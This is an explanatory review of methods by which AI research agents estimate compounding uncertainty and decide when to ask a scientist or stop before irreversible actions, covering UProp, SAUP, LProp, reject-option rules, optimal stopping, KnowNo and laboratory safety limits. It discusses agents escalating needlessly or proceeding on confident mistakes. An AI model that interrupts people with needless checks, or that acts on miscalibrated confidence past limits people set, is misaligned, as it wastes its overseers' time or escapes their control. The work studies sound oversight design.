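Where branches meet, the agent has to combine its confidence in each. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) lists three ways to do this. For two inputs that are 90% and 80% reliable, multiplying them gives 72%, taking the lowest gives 80%, and averaging them gives 85%. The paper recommends taking the lowest when every input must be correct. In this example, that overestimates the chance that both inputs are right unless the 80% input is wrong whenever the 90% input is wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance is 72%.

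A Bayesian network can represent the overlap. It gives the probability of each outcome at a step for every possible state of the steps that feed into it. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) suggests using one to flag steps that are very uncertain or strongly influence later ones. The study is a proof of concept, and a laboratory starting a new kind of project would rarely know the probabilities the network needs.

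### UProp: how much doubt does a step inherit?

An agent can notice a doubt in one step and lose it by the next. Suppose papers conflict on whether an enzyme needs calcium, and the agent is 60% sure that it does. If it writes "the enzyme needs calcium" in its notes, it will treat that as a fact in the next step. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that once a signal of uncertainty is lost between two parts of a system, the people overseeing the system can't recover it.

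Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty at each step into a part that arises there and a part inherited from earlier decisions. In a slightly condensed form, their equation is:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x)

Here x is the task and yₜ is the decision at step t. The entropy H measures how widely the possible decisions are spread. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second, called mutual information, is how much knowing those decisions reduces the uncertainty about yₜ.

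For example, suppose the agent is evenly split on whether the enzyme needs calcium, and its answer determines which buffer it uses. Once it has decided about calcium, it has no doubt about the buffer, so the first term is zero. But across repeated runs it would choose each buffer half the time, which is one bit of uncertainty, all inherited from the calcium decision. An agent that looked only at the buffer step would see no reason to ask.

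Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might have taken. UProp estimates it from ten complete runs of the task, sampling ten possible decisions at each step. The next step inherits little uncertainty if those ten decisions are nearly identical and more if they vary widely.

Duan and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Linux operating system tasks, UProp averaged 0.771 across five language models, against 0.748 for the best existing method. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, it averaged 0.628 against 0.593. These gains are modest, and UProp came slightly behind an existing method for one model on each test. Removing the inherited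 part of the uncertainty score lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067. The inherited part also made up most of the estimated uncertainty after the first few steps.

UProp would be difficult to use in a laboratory. Ten complete runs of the enzyme project would require ten orders at $6,000 each, unless the agent could simulate the experiments. The method also assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations, but real instruments are noisy.

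### SAUP: which steps should count most?

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties of all the steps into one score and give more weight to steps where the agent seems to have gone off course. The formula is a weighted root mean square:

U = √[(1/N) × Σ(WᵢUᵢ)²]

N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty at step i, and Wᵢ is its weight. Squaring gives large uncertainties more influence on the score. If 19 steps have an uncertainty of 0.05 and one has 0.6, the ordinary average is 0.08 and the root mean square with equal weights is 0.14. Tripling the weight of the most uncertain step raises the score to 0.41.

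The weights depend on how far the agent's work has drifted from the original question and how well each action fits the observation that follows it. In the main version, a statistical model uses these measurements to estimate whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course. People have to label example runs to train the model, which would be slow for a new field of research.

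Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on three sets of questions, using two of Meta's Llama 3 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all of which are now old. On StrategyQA, SAUP scored 0.783 to 0.809, while the best existing method for each model scored 0.599 to 0.710. The advantage nearly disappeared with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. SAUP scored 0.778 there, compared with 0.772 for the best existing method and 0.782 for a root mean square with equal weights.

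SAUP's score also can't replace the running product, because it is an average. If the weights are equal, twenty equally uncertain steps get the same score as one such step. The score may help an agent decide which of several finished analyses to show a scientist, but it doesn't give the probability that a 20-step project is right.

### LProp: passing on the alternatives

If an agent passes on only a high uncertainty score, the next step has reason to be careful but no information about what else might be true. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should also pass on the rival answers and the support for each, so that later steps can change course when new evidence arrives. Their system passes on a list of possible answers, each with a probability and part of the model's internal numerical representation of that answer.

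On one statistics question, the model's first draft gave answer D a probability of 92% and answer B, the correct one, 5%. B rose to 77% after the system read a separate derivation, and to 87% after a check of that derivation. If the first step had passed on only "D, 92% confident", the next step would have had no record that B was the main alternative.

Shi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare three ways of passing on information. This table shows how many initially wrong answers each method corrected.

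| Test | Initially wrong | LProp | Short text summary | Answers and probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 291 | 182 | 169 | 144 |
| StrategyQA | 167 | 73 | 63 | 33 |
| MMLU mathematics (multiple choice) | 33 | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| HotpotQA | 267 | 21 | 11 | 1 |

LProp corrected the most errors on every test. In total, it turned 86 right answers into wrong ones, compared with 109 for the method that passed along only answers and probabilities. Even the weakest method passed along the alternatives, so the experiment shows the value of recording why each alternative seemed plausible, but doesn't directly test whether alternatives are better to pass along than a single score.

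The text summary may be the most useful result for laboratories. It corrected 255 errors in total, against LProp's 289, but a scientist can read it, and it doesn't need access to the model's internal representations, which companies with closed models generally don't provide. LProp also can only recover an answer that was on the original list. If the enzyme agent lists a faulty sensor and a different buffer as the possible causes of the high readings, but the real cause is a mislabelled sample, LProp won't find it.

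Shi and colleagues also retested the two earlier methods. On StrategyQA with Qwen3-8B, SAUP scored 0.507 and UProp 0.462, about as good as guessing, while LProp scored 0.687. They used a simpler version of SAUP without the trained weights and gave the agent an extra chance to revise its answer, so their results don't refute the original ones. But they do suggest that a laboratory should test either method on a new model or task before relying on it.

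The tests of UProp, SAUP and LProp used question answering, mathematics problems and computer tasks with answers that the researchers could check. None involved a scientific research project. Testing the methods on research would require records of complete projects in which experts had marked the wrong claims and traced which later claims depended on them.

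## When is a question worth the scientist's time?

To decide whether to ask about a step, the agent has to compare the loss it expects from going on with the scientist's time the question would take. The expected loss depends on both how likely the step is to be wrong and how much harm the mistake would do. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has misread a paper, it may be right to go on if it can correct the mistake in a minute, but to call the scientist if the mistake would ruin a week of experiments.

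### The basic rule

Let p be the agent's confidence that a step is correct. If the agent goes on, it loses nothing when it is right and pays the cost of the error when it is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × cost of error. If it asks, it pays the cost of asking. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × cost of error > cost of asking

which is the same as

p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of error)

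The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from asking a question, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent that is exactly 75% sure has a one-in-four chance of error, so its expected loss is the same whether it continues or asks.

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition programs that could refuse to classify an unclear case. Researchers call this a reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a refusal is one-fifth as bad as a mistake, so the threshold for answering is 80%. It doesn't matter whether the program's chance of being right is 88% or 96%, because it would answer either way. A research agent likewise needs a precise estimate only when its confidence is close to the threshold.

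Suppose the enzyme agent is 90% sure how to read an entry in the laboratory's records, and asking the technician would take 15 minutes. If an error would waste two hours, the threshold is 87.5% and the expected loss from not asking is 12 minutes, so the agent should go on. If an error would waste 40 hours, the threshold is 99.4% and the expected loss is four hours, so the agent should ask.

Often nobody can estimate the loss from an error that precisely, but a rough idea may be enough. If the agent is 90% confident, a 15-minute question is worthwhile when an error would waste more than two and a half hours (15 minutes divided by the 0.1 chance of error). A scientist can probably tell that a spoiled week of measurements is a bigger loss than that, even without an exact figure.

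The rule depends on accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which Chow's rule performed poorly when its probability estimates were far off. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected loss rises with the size of any constant bias in the agent's confidence. For example, if the enzyme agent reports 90% when its actual chance of being right is 80%, it will continue without asking in the two-hour case, even though it should expect to lose 24 minutes to save 15.

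### When the scientist may be wrong too

So far the person has always known the answer. Suppose instead that the person is right with probability q, and that the agent adopts whatever answer it gets. Asking now costs the question plus (1 − q) × cost of error. The agent should ask when

p < q − (cost of asking / cost of error)

If q is 90% and an error is four times as bad as a question, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%, so an agent that is 70% sure should now go on. If the loss from one question is 1, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from going on and 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 from asking.

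This table gives the threshold for a 15-minute question.

| An error would waste | Person always right | Right 95% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 87.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| 40 hours | 99.4% | 94.4% | 89.4% |

When a mistake would waste many hours, the time it takes to ask hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the person is more reliable than the agent. If a mistake would waste 40 hours and the technician is right 90% of the time, an agent that is 90% sure should not ask.

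That seems wrong, probably because the formula assumes that the agent replaces its own answer with the technician's. In a real laboratory, they could compare reasons. If the agent blames the sensor and the technician blames the buffer, their disagreement is a warning, and somebody can check before the 40 hours are lost. The formula therefore undervalues a second opinion from someone who makes different mistakes.

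### What does a question cost?

The burden of answering a question varies from case to case. A technician standing at the instrument may need a minute to answer, but the same question at three in the morning is much more disruptive. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this variation by giving each case its own penalty for refusing to predict.

The wording matters as well. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores the effort an agent's questions take. Each question adds one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have found the answer itself. When people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with the score about which took more effort 75% of the time, excluding ties.

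Zhang and colleagues then limited agents to between one and three questions per customer service task. This reduced the burden on the user by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. The burden fell less in a web research test, where a simulated user held between two and 20 clues and gave out one per question. Averaged over the limits tested, agents lost about 9.5% of their score in both settings, but the burden on the user fell by 54% in customer service and only 16% in research. The two tests used different limits and models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that questions are harder to cut when a person knows many separate things that the agent needs.

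A laboratory may also struggle to weigh a technician's minutes against a contaminated sample. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, describe two approaches that don't require assigning a loss to refusal. The laboratory can limit the average loss on the cases the program handles and let it handle as many as possible within that limit. Or it can fix the share of cases the program handles, called the coverage, and keep the losses on those cases as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a cut-off on the expected loss.

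For example, if the technician has time to check ten of the hundred buffer labels, the agent should ask about the ten with the highest expected loss, and nobody has to decide what a question is worth. Choosing the questions is easy when all hundred labels are available at once. It is harder in a long project, where the agent has to decide whether to ask about one doubt before it knows what others will come up.

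### Would the answer change anything?

An agent can be very unsure about something and still have no reason to ask. Suppose it is 60% sure that an enzyme needs calcium. If calcium would do no harm when the enzyme doesn't need it, the agent can add it to the test buffer without asking. A rule to ask whenever confidence is below 75% would trigger a question whose answer wouldn't change the experiment.

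Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general rule that avoids this. For each possible answer, the agent estimates how well its best action would turn out given that answer. It averages these results, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the result it expects from acting now. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value outweighs the burden of asking. In the calcium example, the question has no value because the best action is the same after either answer.

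Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. One test mixed animal guesses worth one point with diagnoses worth ten. When the penalty for asking was very small, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. One likely reason is that a single threshold treats a wrong animal and a wrong diagnosis as equally bad.

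The calculation needs a list of possible answers, so Dong and colleagues restricted the agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. This would matter in research because, as with LProp, the true answer may not be on the agent's list.

### Should the agent ask now or wait?

An answer can be less useful when it comes late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left information out of agents' instructions, then supplied it at fixed points during the work. This table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on a set of short tool-use tasks.

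| When the agent got the missing information | Goal was unclear | Input data were unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

When the goal was unclear, most of the benefit of asking was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway, although by then it added only three percentage points. The samples were small and most of these tasks took no more than 20 actions, so the percentages may not apply to a month of research. But the result for goals makes sense, because almost everything the agent does depends on the goal.

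Waiting can also help, since the next step may remove the doubt. Suppose the enzyme agent is 80% sure that a faulty sensor caused the high readings. Being wrong would waste two hours, and asking would take 15 minutes of the technician's time. Under the basic rule, the agent should ask, because going on has an expected loss of 24 minutes. But the agent is about to read the instrument's log, which settles such doubts 60% of the time. If it reads the log first and asks only if the doubt remains, it will use an average of six minutes of the technician's time.

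Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. At every step, the agent can either stop and act on what it knows or gather one more piece of evidence. The right choice depends on how much time and other resources the next step would take and how much the agent is likely to learn from it.

### Shaikh's model

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies optimal stopping to a small "junior" language model that can hand a task to a stronger "senior" model rather than to a person. After each step, a program measures a signal, such as how evenly the junior's probabilities are spread over the possible next words. It then raises or lowers the estimated probability that the junior's finished answer will be correct, based on how often that signal accompanied success and failure in earlier runs.

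If the junior had to choose now between handing over and finishing alone, it should hand over when its estimate is below

τₜ = q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for handing over, L is the loss from a wrong answer, κ is the penalty for each junior step, and T − t is the number of steps left. The first two terms are the rule for a fallible expert. The last term raises the threshold early in the task, because handing over early avoids the penalties for many remaining steps.

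This immediate threshold leaves out the value of waiting. Shaikh includes it by working backwards from the final step, where the junior must either hand over or answer. At each earlier step, the junior compares handing over with taking one more step and then choosing well. Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold at each step, provided that the signals are conditionally independent given whether the junior will succeed. Shaikh acknowledges that real signals from a language model aren't independent.

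Shaikh simulated 40,000 tasks of 40 steps each. The junior would get 60% of the tasks right alone, and the senior 90%. The penalties were 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each junior step. The last column is the total of all three penalties.

| Rule | Correct answers | Cost of steps and handovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
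| Always hand over | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Immediate threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Constant threshold, tuned on the simulation | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The immediate threshold started at 83%, well above the junior's 60% chance of success, so the junior handed over 62% of the tasks at the first step. Under optimal stopping, the threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it jumped to 75%. Even a junior with a 30% chance of success kept going, because another step used few resources and might be informative. It eventually handed over 40% of the tasks. Some rules got more answers right than the senior alone, but Shaikh disregards this result because the simulated senior was equally good at easy and hard tasks.

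The optimal rule barely beat a well-chosen constant threshold, which a laboratory could tune on past projects more easily than it could calculate a schedule. But the right threshold depends on what the steps cost. When Shaikh made each junior step ten times as expensive, the optimal threshold was close to 100% for the first half of the task, so the junior should hand over at once. By the same logic, an agent can wait to raise a doubt while it is only reading papers, but should raise it before starting a week of robot time.

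### What poor calibration costs

Shaikh's main theoretical result bounds the extra loss caused by poor estimates. At the immediate threshold, this loss per decision is at most L, the loss from an error, times the average gap between the junior's estimate and the best estimate it could have made from the same signals. If an error wastes 40 hours and the average gap is five percentage points, poor estimates add at most two hours per decision. The actual loss may be much lower, since a poor estimate does no harm unless it puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold.

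Shaikh calls this a result about calibration, but it is also partly about discrimination, because even a perfectly calibrated agent may have ignored evidence about which answers are wrong. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The score worsens both when the probabilities are biased and when the agent fails to separate good answers from bad.

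In the simulation, Shaikh modeled confident mistakes by making up to 30% of the junior's failures produce the same signals as its successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule, but the simulation only partly supports this. At their worst, confident mistakes did more damage than the choice of rule, but the immediate threshold still had a total cost 29% higher than optimal stopping with the same estimates.

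### The coding experiment

Shaikh also ran a small experiment with two real models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 257 short programming tasks. The junior model solved 62.3% of them and the senior model 80.9%. Shaikh had published three predictions in advance.

Shaikh predicted that having the junior model hand over to the senior partway through a task would beat other ways of choosing between the models that use the same amount of computation. In the experiment, it beat one alternative, in which the junior always finishes before a program decides whether to hand over. Handing over partway took 30% fewer tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, to solve about 75% of the tasks. But Shaikh counted tokens from both models equally, although the senior is more than four times as large and needs more computation for each token, so the saving in computation could be smaller. The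 prediction also covered systems that choose a model before any work begins, which Shaikh didn't test.

As was also predicted, the running estimate got better at separating successes from failures as the work went on. Its AUROC rose from 0.51, about as good as guessing, to 0.76 at the end. This is a reason to wait before asking, but the estimate is at its best only after the agent has done all the work.

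The remaining prediction was that the advantage over other methods would shrink as calibration got worse. Shaikh did not test this on the real models. The experiment also did not test the optimal stopping schedule, because the junior used a constant threshold.

The most useful number for the formula may be the senior's success rate on the tasks the junior failed. It was 55.7% (54 of 97), compared with 80.9% on all tasks. A laboratory that set q from a scientist's overall record could overestimate it, because the agent will tend to ask about the hard cases. It should instead measure how often people are right on the questions that agents send them.

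The senior model was always available at the same price, and it took over the task for good. A scientist may be asleep or in a meeting, and usually answers a question and then leaves the agent to continue. The general logic should still hold, but none of Shaikh's thresholds would apply in a laboratory.

### Irreversible actions

The formula works best for mistakes the laboratory can fix, because the harm of a wasted afternoon can be estimated. It works badly for a fire or the loss of an irreplaceable sample. If the person is always right, the confidence the agent needs to proceed without asking approaches 100% as the harm grows, so it should ask about nearly everything. But if the person is right 99% of the time, then under the formula an agent that is 99.5% confident should never ask, however great the harm.

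Small risks of disaster add up over many actions, just as small errors do over many steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that most theories of machine learning ignore this problem because they assume that a learner can recover from any mistake. In their model, an agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it aims to maximise the chance of never causing irreparable harm.

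They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero over time is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They also prove that the agent can safely ask less and less if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this with an agent that acts alone when its situation is close to one it has asked about, and asks otherwise.

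An agent like this asks when a situation is unfamiliar, even if it is confident in its answer, which would protect a laboratory against some confident mistakes. But research is supposed to lead into unfamiliar situations, so an agent doing original work might have to keep asking. The guarantee is also only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, which doesn't help much if the mentor is careless.

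### Where a fixed rule is better

Some decisions should not depend on the agent's confidence. Suppose the enzyme project moves on to releasing engineered bacteria into a pond, and the agent is 99.9% sure that the ethics committee would approve. The agent still needs the committee's actual approval, because that approval is what makes the release permissible.

Physical hazards need fixed rules for a different reason. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, points out that a language model can write instructions that are valid as code but dangerous in a laboratory. The framework therefore puts safety limits in separate software. People set maximum temperatures and pressures, list chemicals that must not be mixed, and mark areas a robot arm must not enter. Before a physical operation, the software reserves the equipment, simulates the step and checks it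 against the limits. While a machine is moving or heating, the software can replace a dangerous command with the nearest safe one.

A temperature limit applies even when the model is confidently wrong. It may also take none of the scientist's time, since the software can block the command. But such a limit protects only against hazards that somebody thought of and that the sensors can measure.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, combines fixed rules with judgement. A few hard constraints, such as refusing to help create biological weapons, apply regardless of instructions. For most other harms, Claude is supposed to weigh the possible harm, including whether it is reversible, against the benefits. The constitution also lists unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault and warns against treating an unhelpful response as automatically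 safe.

Requiring an agent to stop before every irreversible action can take a lot of people's time, even if such actions are rare. Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, about half of them for software engineering, and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, as classified by Claude. At that rate, the 13,679 tool calls in the copper–zinc catalyst project would have included about 109 irreversible ones. If each stop took 15 minutes, stopping for all of them would have taken about 27 hours, in a project where people intervened 16 times.

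An agent that stops before every irreversible step would stop even more often in a laboratory that works with real materials, because nobody can put a drop of reagent back in the bottle. Irreversibility alone is therefore too broad a test. The rule should also depend on how much the laboratory could lose.

Suppose a scientist must approve every order an agent places, each approval takes 15 minutes, and five orders in a hundred are mistaken. Approving a hundred orders takes 25 hours. If the scientist catches all five mistakes and each order is for $6,000, the approvals save $30,000, or $1,200 per hour of the scientist's time. If each order is for $20, they save $4 an hour, and the scientist may be approving orders without reading them by the time a $6,000 one arrives. A spending limit would let the agent place small orders without approval and still stop it before a $6,000 one, even if the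 agent is certain that it has chosen the right variants.

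## How can an agent tell that it is probably wrong?

To apply the thresholds in the last section, an agent has to estimate its chance of being right. It can base that estimate on the language model's output, on activity inside the model, or on a check outside it. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) argues that the kinds of failure a method can predict depend on where it measures uncertainty.

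### Where a warning can come from

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This number depends heavily on length. An answer of ten tokens at 95% each has a probability of 60%, but one of forty such tokens has a probability of 13%, even if both answers mean the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that is less affected by length, in which the program shows the model its own answer and reads the probability the model gives to the word "True".

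The agent can also state how confident it is in each claim as a percentage. But models tend to give high, round numbers and to hedge less than people do, and training on human preferences may make this worse. The percentage can also depend on what the user seems to prefer.

Another method is for the agent to answer the same question several times and use the share of attempts that agree as its confidence. If it concludes in seven out of ten attempts that the sensor caused the forty high readings, its confidence is 70%. This method misses any mistake that the attempts have in common. It is also hard to use on actions with lasting effects, such as placing an order.

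Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording. Suppose an agent tries ten times to explain the high readings and words each explanation differently. It blames the sensor in six, the buffer in three and a mislabelled sample in one. Treating every sentence as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, the most that ten attempts can produce. If a second model first groups the sentences that imply each other, the entropy falls to 1.3 bits. Actions are harder to group, because two differently worded database queries may return the same data, while the same command may have a different result after somebody changes the equipment.

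A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, to predict whether a statement is true. People train it on statements already labelled true or false. Activations can contain signs of an error that don't appear in the text the model writes. However, Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works for actions in long tasks with tools.

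The remaining signal comes from checks outside the model, such as rerunning code, repeating a measurement or looking up a source. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without such feedback, but do better once somebody tells them where the error is. An outside check is less likely to catch an error if it relies on the same assumptions as the original work. Rerunning the platinum calculation in Liverpool would have given the same wrong amount, because the fault was in an assumption.

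| Signal | What the agent needs | Extra work at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Only the model's text | About one line of text |
| Agreement | Only the model's text | One run per attempt |
| Semantic entropy | The model's text and a way to compare meanings | One run per attempt, plus the comparisons |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled examples | Almost none |
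| Outside check | Something independent to check against | From seconds of computing to days in the laboratory |

*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) points out that researchers designed the methods based on probabilities, stated confidence and repeated sampling mainly for single answers. In a long project, the score for each step may also leave out uncertainty carried over from earlier steps.

### Choosing which claims to ask about

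In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between coverage and risk, the error rate among the cases answered.

Suppose an agent ranks ten claims from most to least confident, and the claims ranked 7, 9 and 10 are wrong. The agent keeps the claims at the top of the list and asks a human scientist about the others.

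| Claims kept | Coverage | Wrong claims kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 6 | 60% | 0 | 0% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. Asking two questions lowers the error rate from 30% to 12.5%. The third question is a needless escalation, and it raises the error rate slightly because it removes a correct claim from the ones the agent keeps. The fourth question lowers the error rate to zero.

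Suppose another agent makes the same ten claims but gives 70% confidence to each. Like the agent that gave 80% to every buffer label, it is perfectly calibrated but has no basis for choosing which claims to ask about. If it picks at random, its expected error rate among the claims it keeps is 30%, however many it asks about. The first agent's error rate, averaged over all ten possible levels of coverage, is 7.9%.

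A score with a good calibration curve may separate easy questions from hard ones without separating the right answer to a hard question from the wrong ones. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods with good overall calibration often have this problem. For the enzyme agent, such a score could show that the forty readings are hard to explain, which is enough reason to ask. But if nobody were available, the score wouldn't help the agent choose between the sensor and the buffer as the explanation.

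### When the expert is better at some questions

Selective prediction considers only the agent's chance of being wrong. Learning to defer also considers the expert's chance of being wrong on the same question. Lin and colleagues trace the method to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. It trains a system to minimise the average of

(1 − r) × agent's loss + r × (expert's loss + cost of asking)

where r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy is the last section's rule for a fallible person, except that the person's reliability can differ from question to question.

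For example, suppose an error would waste two hours and a question takes the technician 15 minutes.

| Question | Agent right | Technician right | Expected loss from going on | Expected loss from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did somebody replace the sensor that week? | 70% | 99% | 36 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Will this change near the surface stabilise the enzyme? | 60% | 55% | 48 minutes | 69 minutes |

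The agent is less sure about the surface change, but it should ask the technician only about the sensor. If it asked only when its confidence was below 65%, it would get both decisions wrong, asking about the surface change and not about the sensor.

It is hard to learn how good each person is at each kind of question, because the system needs examples that the person has answered and that have known correct answers. A laboratory with two technicians won't have many. Some common ways of training these systems can also fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data, according to a proof that Lin and colleagues cite.

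### KnowNo: ask if more than one option remains

Suppose somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for cases like this. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the software removes the options below a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

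The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. People first mark the right option in N earlier scenarios. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. If the user accepts an error rate of ε, the software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position

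(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

It then keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.

For example, with 99 scenarios and an accepted error rate of 10%, the software takes the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. The robot would ask if the model gave the plastic bowl 70% and the metal one 20%, but would act if it gave them 92% and 5%.

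The set is guaranteed to contain the right option with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no worse than the 90th score. That 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter cut-off so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the calibration set they had.

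KnowNo can meet its success target even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but it takes up more of people's time by asking for help more often. OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options on the list, yet its plans still met an 85% success target. KnowNo asked for help in 86% of scenarios with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues treated each whole task as one calibration example and scored it by its worst step. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The robot completed 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials.

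### Why research strains the guarantee

KnowNo's guarantee depends on four main assumptions: new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes everything relevant, and the robot can do what it has chosen to do. The last assumption failed in an office kitchen test, where the robot had the right plan in 87% of scenarios, above the target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks.

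For a long research project, each calibration example would be a whole project in which somebody has marked the right choice at every step. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 of these. With fewer, the formula keeps every option, so the agent always asks. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 examples of a short tabletop task, but few laboratories will ever have records of 400 comparable enzyme projects.

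Longer projects also lead to more questions. Since the score comes from the worst step, each extra step is another chance for the model to have given the right option a low probability. This lowers the cut-off, so more options pass it at every step.

It is even harder for an agent to tell that it is probably wrong in a new field, because the old projects may not resemble the new one. Even when they do, a 95% success rate is an average that could combine 99% on routine decisions with a much lower rate on unusual ones. KnowNo lets the person supply an option that isn't on the list, but this doesn't help if every hypothesis anyone has thought of is wrong.

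### Work since KnowNo

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) no longer assume that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system samples several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A model that handles images and text then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If several outcomes pass the conformal cut-off, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. A laboratory could use the same distinction to send questions about the goal to the lead scientist and reports of a jammed robot to the technician.

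In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) try to remove the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. They consider a hospital that allows at most 5% of a model's released answers to fail an automatic check of things like dosage. The model keeps changing as it learns, and the hospital wants the limit to hold throughout, not only on average over a year. The method keeps a running tally of evidence for each possible confidence threshold. At a 5% limit, one failure counts about as much against a threshold as 19 passes count for it. The method uses the most permissive threshold that has enough evidence behind it, and releases nothing if no threshold does.

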